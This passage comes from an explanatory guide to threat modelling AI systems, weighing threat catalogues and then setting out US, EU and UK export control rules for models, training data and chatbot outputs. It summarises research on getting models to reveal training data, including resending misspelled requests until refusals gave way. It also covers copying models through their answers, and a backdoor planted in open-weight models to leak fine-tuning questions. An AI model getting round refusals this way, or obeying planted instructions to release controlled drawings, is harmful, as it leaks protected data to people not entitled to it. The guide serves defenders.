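Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026), a summary of a Black Hat security conference talk, argues that most of these catalogues take too much effort for what they find. It says that teams need a lot of training to use a catalogue and spend time rediscovering things that STRIDE already covers. It also says that many of the findings are academic, repeat standard security work or can't be acted on. The company sells threat modelling training and developed PHANTOM-B as the alternative, so it has an interest in the argument.

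Methods written for AI systems can take a long time to apply. Version 5.1.0 of ATLAS had 140 techniques and sub-techniques. At one minute each, a team would need well over two hours to consider them all for a single part of its diagram, compared with under an hour for a whole PHANTOM-B session. A method that takes too long may also go unused. In an article by ReversingLabs, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that most teams deploying AI have never touched the AI Exchange's guidance.

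OWASP has tried to reduce the effort with Threat Advisor, an AI assistant that uses people's answers about their system to suggest threats from the Exchange. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, points out in the same article that the tool can use only the information users give it, and that most organisations struggle to describe their boundaries and data flows. If a user never mentions the photo agency, the tool's questions can't cover it. The tool also runs on Google's NotebookLM, so a company with controlled technical data would have to keep that data out of its description of the system.

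The complaint about repetition has some support too. Jeff Williams, the founder of OWASP, told ReversingLabs that "the most serious risks aren't AI-related", and Maugeri counted published software flaws and found that most of the AI-related ones were traditional. But Shostack's ratings of how distinctive each method's threats are, in the white paper's table, support the complaint for only some of the catalogues. The Top 10 scores low and ATLAS medium, while the AI Exchange, SAIF and Berryville's analysis of language models score high, the same as PHANTOM-B. SAIF also scores high for detail and low for effort to use. By Shostack's ratings, then, a team can get much more detail than PHANTOM-B offers with somewhat more learning.

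The low score for the Top 10 is based on the 2025 edition. As an example of repetition, Shostack cites its separate entries for sensitive information disclosure and for leaks of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. STRIDE classes both as information disclosure. OWASP replaced that edition a month after the white paper appeared, but the new one still has separate entries for sensitive information disclosure and "hidden context exposure", so the criticism probably still applies.

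A caller that uses the catalogue may fairly feel it has wasted an afternoon on risks only its supplier can control, but an organisation that trains its own model can act on many of the same risks. Shostack's complaint is therefore strongest for callers and weakest for the organisations that PHANTOM-B leaves out.

Detail also helps when the general prompt is too vague, as it did when Hernan and colleagues found the salesperson's duplicate sales. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, makes a similar case for ATLAS because, in its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a formality.

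A catalogue can also show where several attacks depend on the same step, which eight general prompts would not be enough to do. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. The Center matched attack patterns to ATLAS techniques, diagrammed the order in which the techniques occurred, and identified the ones attackers relied on most.

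However, a team that knows about an attack may not look for it in the right place. Nagaraja and Bahsi knew about poisoning but left it out of their healthcare analysis. A short question attached to the model's supplier would have helped them more than a longer list of attacks.

The machine shop therefore doesn't need to work through every catalogue. It could apply STRIDE to the whole diagram and PHANTOM-B to the chatbot, then ask the AI Exchange's questions wherever data enters training or retrieval. ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy are more useful afterwards, when the team has a specific threat in mind, such as the agency's photographs, and wants to know how such an attack works and what the attacker would need.

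## When does a model, its data or its output count as an export?

The machine shop couldn't use any of the methods described so far to identify which of its threats could also break export law. If the shop's chatbot shows a customer's drawing to a foreign employee, a team using STRIDE would call this information disclosure. Whether it is also an export depends on what the drawing contains and where the employee comes from, so the team can't find exports on its diagram just by looking for flows that cross a border.

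### Two sets of US rules

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them and keeps the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence articles on the US Munitions List. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes from the EAR anything that the ITAR control exclusively, so a team should check the Munitions List first. Most other items in the United States are subject to the EAR, but many don't need a licence.

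Both regimes control information as well as objects. The EAR term is "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, or to do related work such as repairs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition includes drawings, photographs, computer-aided design files and spoken explanations. The ITAR term is "technical data". eCFR's *Technical data*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations, defines this as information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defence article, along with software directly related to one. The definition excludes general principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities". The shop's chatbot can therefore explain why heat treatment hardens steel, but it might release technical data if it gives the exact treatment for a missile part.

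### Release and deemed exports

A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled information, or receives the information in speech or writing. A release inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to the person's own country. Boston College's *Key Definitions* compares how the two regimes decide which country that is. If an engineer has given up Chinese citizenship for Canadian, the EAR count only Canada, while the ITAR count both countries. The regimes also differ in other ways that affect a diagram:

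| | EAR | ITAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nationality that counts | Most recent citizenship or permanent residency | Every citizenship held now or in the past, and any current permanent residency |
| Software shown to a foreign person in the US | Source code counts, object code (the form a computer runs) does not | Any software directly related to a defence article counts |
| Information on a public website | Normally outside the rules | Outside the rules only if it became public through a listed channel |

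According to the ITAR definitions reproduced by CustomsMobile, a company needs authorisation to give a foreign person a password or key that "can cause or enable" access to unencrypted technical data, even if nobody has used it yet. The EAR require authorisation only if the company knows that an unauthorised release would result. But "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability of such a release and deliberately avoiding the facts, so a company can't protect itself by never asking where its outside IT support staff come from.

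An ordinary diagram might show "staff" as one external entity. In an export-sensitive system, the team has to show US persons and foreign persons separately and record the nationalities of the foreign persons.

### Published information

Under the EAR, information is "published", and so outside the rules, once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on an open website is enough. The ITAR list the channels that count, such as bookshops, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. Other public releases count only after the responsible government department has approved them. A program that collects training data could therefore download a drawing from a public website and bring ITAR technical data into the dataset.

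Both regimes also exclude fundamental research that scientists ordinarily publish. Under the EAR, the exclusion ends if a company decides to keep the results to itself. Under an exception to the EAR's rule on websites, files for making a firearm's frame or receiver stay controlled, even on the open internet, if they are ready to load into a computer-controlled machine tool.

### When an encrypted transfer is not an export

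The EAR don't treat sending or storing encrypted information as an export if it meets four conditions:

- The information is unclassified.
- It has end-to-end encryption, so it stays unreadable between the sender and the intended recipient, and no third party has the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption complies with the US standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the information in a Country Group D:5 country, meaning one under a US arms embargo, such as China.

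The ITAR conditions, in eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, are similar but also limit who can receive the data. The recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States, or someone else with authorisation.

These rules suit an encrypted backup whose key never leaves the shop. They help much less with a hosted language model, because the supplier's server has to decrypt the question and any retrieved passages before the model can process them. So the team still has to find out where the server is and whether any foreign person at the supplier can read the text.

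### Wassenaar, the EU and the UK

Many countries base their control lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 states. A 2026 analysis by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains how the arrangement's terms apply to AI. Controls cover software if a list describes it, or if it was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a controlled item. They cover technology only if it is "required" for a controlled item to reach its controlled performance. Basic scientific research and information in the public domain are generally exempt. Catch-all controls can extend to unlisted software and technology meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

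The EU and UK dual-use rules both treat emailing or uploading controlled technology to someone abroad as an export, and the EU regulation expressly includes making it available electronically to people outside the EU. Neither has a general equivalent of the US "deemed export" rule, which covers releases to foreign nationals inside the country, although the UK also controls some domestic transfers connected with weapons of mass destruction. A company chatbot in Birmingham could therefore usually show a controlled drawing to a foreign employee in the same office without a UK licence, but not to an employee in an overseas branch. If the drawing came from the United States, the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) would still apply, because they cover US-origin items wherever they are and treat a release to a national of a third country as a re-export.

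SIPRI notes that governments differ in how strictly they interpret "specially designed", so a model might need a licence in one country but not in another. Authorities also struggle to detect electronic transfers and rely on measures such as audits and digital forensics to prove violations.

### What "required" and "specially designed" mean

In the EAR, "required" technology is only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. BIS gives the example of a product that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. With production technologies A, B and C, a manufacturer can make the product run at no more than 399 MHz. If the manufacturer also uses D and E, the product can run at 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required", even though the manufacturer uses all five.

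An item is "specially designed" if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. Software can also qualify because it is for use in or with a listed item. This second test would be very broad on its own, so the EAR exclude some software, including software developed for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind, and software developed for use with both controlled items and certain uncontrolled or lightly controlled ones.

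A company can use either exclusion only if it has documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts. A team that builds a model should therefore write down what the model is for while developing it.

### Algorithms and training data

SIPRI looks for signs of a controlled purpose at each stage of a model's development. A basic learning algorithm usually fails the "required" test because it has so many other uses, even if the finished model is controlled. It would be like technology A, B or C in the 400 MHz example. Developers also share most such algorithms openly. But code that a company writes solely to guide a missile is software for use in a defence article.

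Some training data is already controlled, such as a customer's drawing of a controlled part, which remains controlled when the shop copies it into a dataset. Other data becomes more sensitive as people prepare it. SIPRI says that raw data is not inherently enabling, but that labelling and structuring it increasingly reflect what the developer wants the model to do. For example, a mixed collection of photographs of metal probably enables nothing in particular, but the same photographs might meet the test if an expert labelled them to show which flaws a manufacturer must avoid in a controlled turbine blade.

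Many arms producers label their own data or commission datasets, which makes the data's purpose easier to establish. The hardest cases are data and models that developers sell for general use and a buyer then puts into a weapon. SIPRI thinks controls can't cover all of these without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

### Trained models

It is unclear whether a model's weights are software or technology. Inside the United States, the EAR's deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code. If a company gives a foreign employee a copy of the weights, the rule therefore applies if weights are technology, but not if they are more like object code. BIS classified the weights of advanced models as technology when it created ECCN 4E091 for them (the "E" stands for technology). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also concludes that access to weights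 is probably a release of technology.

A model built to process signals from a controlled radar could well meet either test, but a general-purpose model doesn't meet them merely because an army could use it. The shop's chatbot would fall between these cases if the shop fine-tuned it on controlled drawings, because the weights might let someone recover a controlled dimension. None of the definitions deals with this case directly. But if a user can get the dimension by asking, the shop would struggle to argue that sending the weights abroad doesn't also send the dimension.

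### Outputs

Both regimes define controlled information by its content, regardless of who or what produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* therefore argues that a model's answer can be controlled like any other document. It describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute worked with an ITAR expert to question models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of defence article. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get round the models' safeguards.

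The testers didn't build anything to check whether the answers were correct. Correctness also matters legally, because a wrong figure is hard to describe as "necessary" or "required" for making something. But a company could hardly rely on that defence, since it would have to know which of its model's answers were wrong.

Just Security gives three reasons why a model's answers may not count as already published, even if the model learned from public sources. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published. Some of its sources may be public enough for the EAR but not for the ITAR. And an answer to one user isn't a publication, even if anyone can use the model.

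Just Security considers the company that develops and deploys a model its most likely exporter, because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards the model has. Civil liability is strict, so the company could be responsible even if a user manipulated the model. By the same reasoning, the machine shop would probably be the exporter if its chatbot retrieved a controlled drawing and showed it to a foreign person. Neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on outputs when the article appeared.

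### The Fable and Mythos directive

The US government first used export controls to restrict access to an AI model in June 2026. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June about the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said the letter ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. Within hours, it had disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

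Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to specific customers in China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to the Harvard Law Review, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia and China. But the order applied to people from every foreign country, and the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

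The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which were present in other public models.

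On 23 June a legal technology company sued the government over the directive. According to Digital Policy Alert, Commerce withdrew the directive on 30 June, after 18 days.

### Is access to a hosted model an export?

Rozenshtein distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on its outputs and on any access to it. Export law applies most clearly to the weights, but customers of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the supplier's foreign employees. To justify cutting off foreign customers, the Commerce Department would have to show that either access or outputs count as exports.

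The main objection to controlling access to a model is that access doesn't release anything. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law didn't clearly cover remote access.

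Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to release because the model can be extracted. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek practise extraction. Harvard Law Review compares extraction with working back from object code to source code, which a skilled programmer can do with difficulty. The EAR still leave object code out of the deemed-export rule. The comparison is good while extraction remains laborious, but would weaken if extraction became easy.

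Commerce has a better argument about outputs. If an answer contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, the user has received that information, which counts as a "release" without a broad reading of the term. However, the letter named two whole models and didn't identify any controlled item that their answers might help someone make. Rozenshtein says the government would have to defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

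The regulations' wording seems to favour the view that access alone isn't an export, but Commerce's withdrawal of the directive didn't settle the question. In the meantime, any flow in an engineer's diagram that carries a model's answers to a foreign person needs a mark if the answers could contain controlled technical data. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* goes further and advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

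### The rules since November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Following an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" in place of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)", so a search of recent rules for "AI" alone may miss the relevant parts.

BIS's interim final rule on remote GPU access formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that this removes ECCN 4E091. Model weights therefore no longer have a classification of their own, but they may still need a licence if they meet the "required" or "specially designed" test for another controlled item. An engineer should check the date of any copy of the EAR, because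 the August 2026 text still contains a related rule on weights produced abroad, including those of fine-tuned models.

Under the new controls, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", roughly equal to 750 Nvidia H100 chips, and the total can include several linked data centres.

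A data centre that passes the threshold later also needs a licence, and those already above it have 90 days to get one. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. Exporters now also need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on. US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from this rule.

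These controls apply to chips and how data centres use them, and don't make asking a language model a question an export. The machine shop is unlikely to come near the threshold. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could change. The government is also developing a separate framework for AI models. It had not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

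## What more can go wrong when the system is export-controlled?

The operator of an export-controlled system can break the law even when nobody attacks the system and all its security works as intended. Suppose one of the machine shop's quality engineers is a foreign person with no licence for a customer's controlled drawings. The engineer logs in normally, asks the chatbot how hard a certain bracket should be, and gets the correct answer from a controlled drawing. The shop has probably made a deemed export.

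The shop's security didn't prevent this because trust boundaries are based on privilege, while export boundaries depend on nationality, location and end use. Access control keeps the drawing from people who lack permission to read it. It doesn't stop the engineer, who has permission but cannot lawfully receive the drawing.

A team could read STRIDE's "information disclosure" to include unlawful recipients, but would have no reason to when working from an ordinary diagram, which places the engineer among the "staff" on the trusted side of the boundary. Like the engineer, the dishonest photo agency was easy to miss because it had permission for everything it did.

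*ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a note by the law firm Friling Law, warns that lawful immigration status doesn't remove the risk of a deemed export, because a work visa doesn't make someone a US person. Its examples of possible deemed exports are routine in software development: giving a foreign engineer access to a code repository, debugging controlled code together, and discussing a design on a video call.

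### Drawing the export boundary

A team can add export boundaries to the data flow diagram it already has:

1. *Mark the data.* The team marks every store and flow that could contain controlled technical data, and notes which rules apply. This includes copies and derived data, such as the search index, the weights, the logs and the backups.
2. *Describe the people and places.* Besides splitting staff by nationality, the team records which country each server is in and who administers it.
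3. *Draw the line.* In a second colour, the team draws a boundary between the people and places that may receive the data and those that may not. Different drawings may need different boundaries, because a licence may cover one engineer and one project.
4. *Justify each crossing.* For every flow that crosses the line, the team writes down what makes it lawful, such as a licence or qualifying encryption. If it can't find anything, it has found a threat.

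On the shop's diagram, the chatbot serves people on both sides of the line, so the team has to mark the flow of answers to foreign staff as potentially carrying controlled data, even though most answers won't. The system also needs to know each user's nationality, which Anthropic didn't know when it had to disable two models for everyone in June 2026.

A boundary based on end use is harder to define because end use can change while the system stays the same. A customer's ownership can change too. The November 2026 chip rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters and data centres to check whether anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. That rule doesn't cover drawings, but it shows how a change of owner could put a customer on the other side of an export boundary.

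Some violations don't appear as data flows. The ITAR also control "defense services", which include helping foreign persons to design or integrate a defence article. According to Friling Law, training, consulting or optimisation work on an AI system may qualify even if no data is transferred. A diagram of files and servers won't show an engineer giving advice over the phone, so the team has to ask about this kind of work separately.

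### Six ways for controlled data to get out

| Path | Who receives the data | Does it need an attacker? | Why a team may miss it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval returns a controlled document | Any user who asks a relevant question | No | Permissions usually follow projects, not nationality |
| The model reproduces its training data | Any user, especially one who knows part of the document | Not always | The original file never leaves its store |
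| Someone copies the model through queries | Whoever sends the queries | Yes | Each question looks ordinary |
| The company copies the weights to a foreign site | Staff and administrators there | No | It looks like a backup or a faster server |
| Logs and prompts go to an outside provider | The provider's staff | No | Monitoring tools are often missing from the diagram |
| Foreign administrators or labellers do their jobs | Those workers | No | The work takes place inside the trust boundary |

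Retrieval is the most direct path to an unlawful release, because the system is built to find relevant documents and pass on their contents. Limiting searches to documents the user has permission to open doesn't help if those already include ones the user can't lawfully receive. A summary can also be a release, since the law applies to the information rather than the file.

Logs can leak more than the chatbot itself. A full log of a retrieval system contains each question, the retrieved passages and the answer, so it gradually becomes a second collection of controlled documents. If the shop sends its logs to an outside error-tracking service, that service's support staff may be able to read them. Deleting a drawing from the file store doesn't delete the copies in the logs.

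Labellers have to see the photographs, so encryption can't protect the data from them. They also need instructions, which may be more sensitive than the photographs because they explain which flaws matter. The labelling contractor is therefore a possible recipient of an export as well as a possible source of poisoned data.

When weights reach a foreign site, the people there can query the model as often as they like without appearing in the shop's logs. A draft chapter by drsezzer on the security of AI research points out that a trained model is likely to be easier to steal than its training data because it is smaller. A thief can then take their time trying to recover sensitive information from the model. How much they could recover depends on how much it has memorised.

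### Can a model reproduce its training data?

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) measured how often a private value must appear in fine-tuning data before an attacker can extract it. The researchers added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to a dataset of 75,000 other examples, repeating each between 1 and 50 times, and fine-tuned four small models of one or two billion parameters. The attacker could only query the finished model, and knew the text just before each value but not the value itself.

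Two of the models leaked at least half of the values that had appeared 10 times. A third reached that level only at 50 repetitions, and the fourth, VaultGemma, never reached it. Google had pre-trained VaultGemma with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one example can affect a model. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the models with differential privacy, they extracted nothing from any of them, but performance suffered to varying degrees.

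A controlled dimension could easily be repeated ten times, because it may appear on every revision of a drawing and again in the quotation, the inspection report and several emails. Even one appearance can be enough for an attacker to extract it. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), a similar attack recovered 33.5% of the phone numbers that appeared only once in one small model's fine-tuning data, and 44.8% for another model. It recovered over 94% of the numbers that appeared five times in the second model's data.

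Repetition doesn't reliably predict memorisation in every system, however. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that the frequency of personal data was a poor predictor. Fine-tuning consistently increased the amount of extractable personal data in smaller models, but not in those with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A team therefore can't declare a drawing safe just because it appears fewer than ten times, and would have to test its own model.

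Large commercial models can memorise much longer passages. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four models from 2025 the opening words of a book and asked them to continue it exactly. If a model made a reasonable start, they kept asking for more. They extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly misspelled versions of the request until one worked, which took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

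Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. Popular books also appear online in many copies and extracts, unlike a customer's drawing. The experiment shows that a model's weights can hold a long document almost word for word and that refusals don't reliably protect it, but it provides little evidence about a document that appeared only a few times in the training data.

Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text from its earlier training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model only on novels by Haruki Murakami and then extracted passages from books by other authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels had a similar effect, while computer-generated stories had very little. A base model may have learned from controlled drawings that somebody posted online. If so, a company could make that information easier to extract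 by fine-tuning the model on its own harmless documents.

In all of these experiments, people were trying to get data out. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) examines what happens when nobody is trying. It compares the output of three open models with their complete training data. When the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document, the longest matching stretch averaged 25 to 32 tokens. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, the average was 13 to 18 tokens, and at most 0.03% of responses were long passages that matched the training data in full.

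In three of four comparisons, the models reproduced about the same amount of training text, or more, when given no prompt or only one common word as they did under attack. Most of the reproduced text was licences, code and templates that appear many times in the data. For the shop, this suggests that an ordinary question is much more likely to release a controlled drawing through retrieval than through memorised text. But Barmina and colleagues measured stretches of matching text in pre-trained models, and a controlled dimension may be only a few characters long. None of these studies tested engineering data.

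A team that runs its own memorisation test also needs to try similar text that was not in the training data, for comparison. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that a capable model can repeat text already in the prompt, which may look like memorisation. The shop should also switch retrieval off during the test, or it won't know whether a dimension came from the weights or the file store.

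### Copying a model through its answers

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods of model extraction. Each used 1,000 queries to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to train an 8-billion-parameter copy.

The copies averaged between 55.8% and 61.1% on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. These scores don't show how much the copies gained from the attack, because the smaller model already had some abilities. The differences between attacks are more informative. The copy that wrote least like the original was among the most accurate, and it was more accurate than the copy that wrote most like the original. Someone who wants controlled know-how needs only the correct answers, so a copy that sounds nothing like the original may still be a serious leak.

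More queries didn't always produce a better copy. Two of the four attacks that Liu and colleagues tried with up to 10,000 queries became less accurate as the number rose. A limit on queries is therefore a poor measure of what an attacker can learn. Detection was also unreliable. Two detectors recognised questions generated from templates by an attack, but could barely tell normal use apart from attack questions drawn from ordinary datasets. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each query may look plausible alone, and that signs of an attack build up only over many requests.

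A copy of a classifier such as the crack detector can agree with the original most of the time and still differ on individual cases. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, copied small networks that made predictions from US census data. One attack produced copies that agreed with the originals more than 91% of the time on all three tasks. The researchers then made thousands of slight variations of each copy. When predicting income, the variant that differed most from the copy gave 8% to 10% of people a different prediction than the copy did, even when the variations were very small. So an attacker with a stolen crack detector would have a useful inspection tool, but couldn't be sure which borderline parts the shop's own detector would pass.

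Companies have reported extraction on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Each account averaged roughly 670 exchanges, which a busy customer could easily match. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with unrelated requests from other customers.

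Anthropic supports export controls and uses the episode to argue for them, so it has an interest in the attacks appearing serious. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that it is unclear and disputed how much ability such copying transfers, because training a model on another model's answers doesn't always improve it. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading companies have had mixed success in detecting and preventing misuse.

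A model that few outsiders can query is less exposed to extraction than Claude. But a single answer from an export-sensitive system can be a release of controlled technology, long before anyone has a working copy of the model. A series of answers can also reveal more than any one of them. For example, a user might ask for one step of a controlled process each week, and a filter that checks each answer separately might let them all through.

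### What changes for data manipulation

Controlled technology makes state-backed attackers more plausible. drsezzer says that a hostile state might target defence-related models to copy them cheaply or to learn how to evade them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* says that suspected state-sponsored groups were among those who had used Claude in cyber operations over the previous six months. This does not show that they have poisoned anyone's training data.

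If a backdoor needs a few hundred poisoned examples, they will be more conspicuous in a small dataset of 2,000 photographs than in one of 2 million. But a small dataset may have only two or three suppliers, so the team depends heavily on each one. The shop can't download more photographs of a controlled part, so if it throws out everything from a suspect supplier, it may not have enough left to train the detector.

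Few people can inspect the data for poisoning, because every inspector must be legally allowed to see it. If the shop sends suspicious files to a foreign specialist or uploads them to a data-checking service abroad, that can itself be an export. Export rules therefore exclude some of the people most likely to notice poisoning.

Manipulated data can also cause a release that breaches export law. For example, a planted instruction could make the chatbot show controlled drawings to a foreign employee. If the chatbot relies on labels to decide who can see a drawing, an attacker could get the same result by changing the drawing's label from "controlled" to "public".

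### A foreign base model

Many teams start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and some of these models come from countries that export controls are meant to keep technology from. Downloading one doesn't export the shop's data, and the shop's questions stay on its own computers if it runs the model there. Calling the same model on the developer's servers abroad would send those questions out of the country. The developer can also receive controlled data later, for instance if the shop sends examples when asking for technical support.

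The remaining worry is that the developer may have put something in the weights. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, demonstrated an attack that would suit a developer interested in its users' private data:

1. Before releasing the model, the developer trains it to respond to a special instruction by repeating a question from its training data, beginning with a given word.
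2. A company downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private questions and answers. Some common tools train the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, so it also learns the questions.
3. The developer sends the special instruction to the finished model, which now repeats the company's questions.

The researchers tried this on four Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private questions word for word, and up to 94.9% when they knew how the questions began. The backdoor barely affected the models' scores on a general knowledge test, so a team that checked only such scores wouldn't notice it. The attack recovers questions rather than answers, but a question in the shop's training data might contain the text of a drawing.

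This was a laboratory demonstration and provides no evidence that any released model contains such a backdoor. The method worked on Llama, from the US company Meta, as well as on the Chinese Qwen models, so it doesn't depend on where a model comes from. A foreign developer's government may give the developer a stronger motive to plant a backdoor, or pressure it to do so. To use the backdoor, the developer has to be able to query the finished model, directly or through someone else, which makes a public chatbot much riskier than one that only a few employees can use. A backdoor that makes an agent contact the attacker by itself, like the one Hu and colleagues planted, wouldn't require that access.

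### Does privacy threat modelling help?

LINDDUN, a threat modelling method for privacy, covers cases where an organisation misuses data without any outside attacker. It is named after seven threats: linking records about a person, identifying the person, non-repudiation, detecting that data about someone exists, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. Non-compliance is the most useful here because STRIDE has no equivalent. A team that checks whether each data flow complies with the rules has a chance of noticing the foreign engineer.

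Other parts of LINDDUN fit less well. It protects the people whom data describes, and a drawing of a bracket doesn't describe anyone. It also treats non-repudiation as a threat, because a person may have good reasons to deny something. But an exporter wants an indisputable record of who received each drawing.

*PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, February 2026) presents a tool that extends LINDDUN to attacks on models. Two of its additions are membership inference, which establishes whether a particular record was in the training data, and model inversion, which reconstructs sensitive features of that data from the model's output. If a competitor used membership inference to establish that the crack detector had been trained on a certain missile part, it would learn who the shop's customers are. A photograph reconstructed through model inversion might reveal the part's shape.

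PriMod4AI works through the diagram one flow at a time. For each flow, the user records the source, the destination, the type of data, what is sensitive about it and the model's lifecycle stage. The tool looks up the seven most relevant passages in two collections, one on LINDDUN and the other on AI attacks, and gives them to a language model, which lists the threats that apply.

Savaliya and colleagues tested the tool on a face-recognition system and a self-driving car system, each with two language models. The tool found between 77.5% and 85.2% of the flow-and-category pairs identified by PILLAR, an earlier tool that automates LINDDUN. The two models gave fairly similar results, but one found 11 kinds of AI-specific threat in the car system and the other found 7. No expert had drawn up a list of the correct answers, so the test can't show whether the longer list was better.

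The collection of AI attacks includes training-data extraction, model extraction, theft of weights and leaks through monitoring logs, which together cover much of the table of release paths. But it doesn't help a team identify the release to the foreign engineer, because its entry on non-compliance is about privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, and the fields that describe a flow don't include the recipient's nationality. A company could add fields for nationality, location and end use, but adding them to an ordinary STRIDE diagram would take less work.

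PriMod4AI does have a practical advantage for a company with controlled data. It uses openly available language models, which the company could run on its own hardware without describing its system to an outside provider. OWASP's Threat Advisor would require that disclosure, as would PILLAR, which the researchers ran on OpenAI's servers.

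## How should a team rank the threats and choose defences?

The machine shop now has more threats than it can deal with at once, including a dishonest photo agency and a foreign engineer who asks an innocent question. Choosing among them belongs to the third of Shostack's four questions, "What are we going to do about it?" In *Focus on high priority threats*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack warns against ranking threats any earlier. A team that ranks while it is still searching tends to pick the threats that come to mind first and stop once it has a few that look serious, and it may never go back to look for the others.

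### Likelihood times impact

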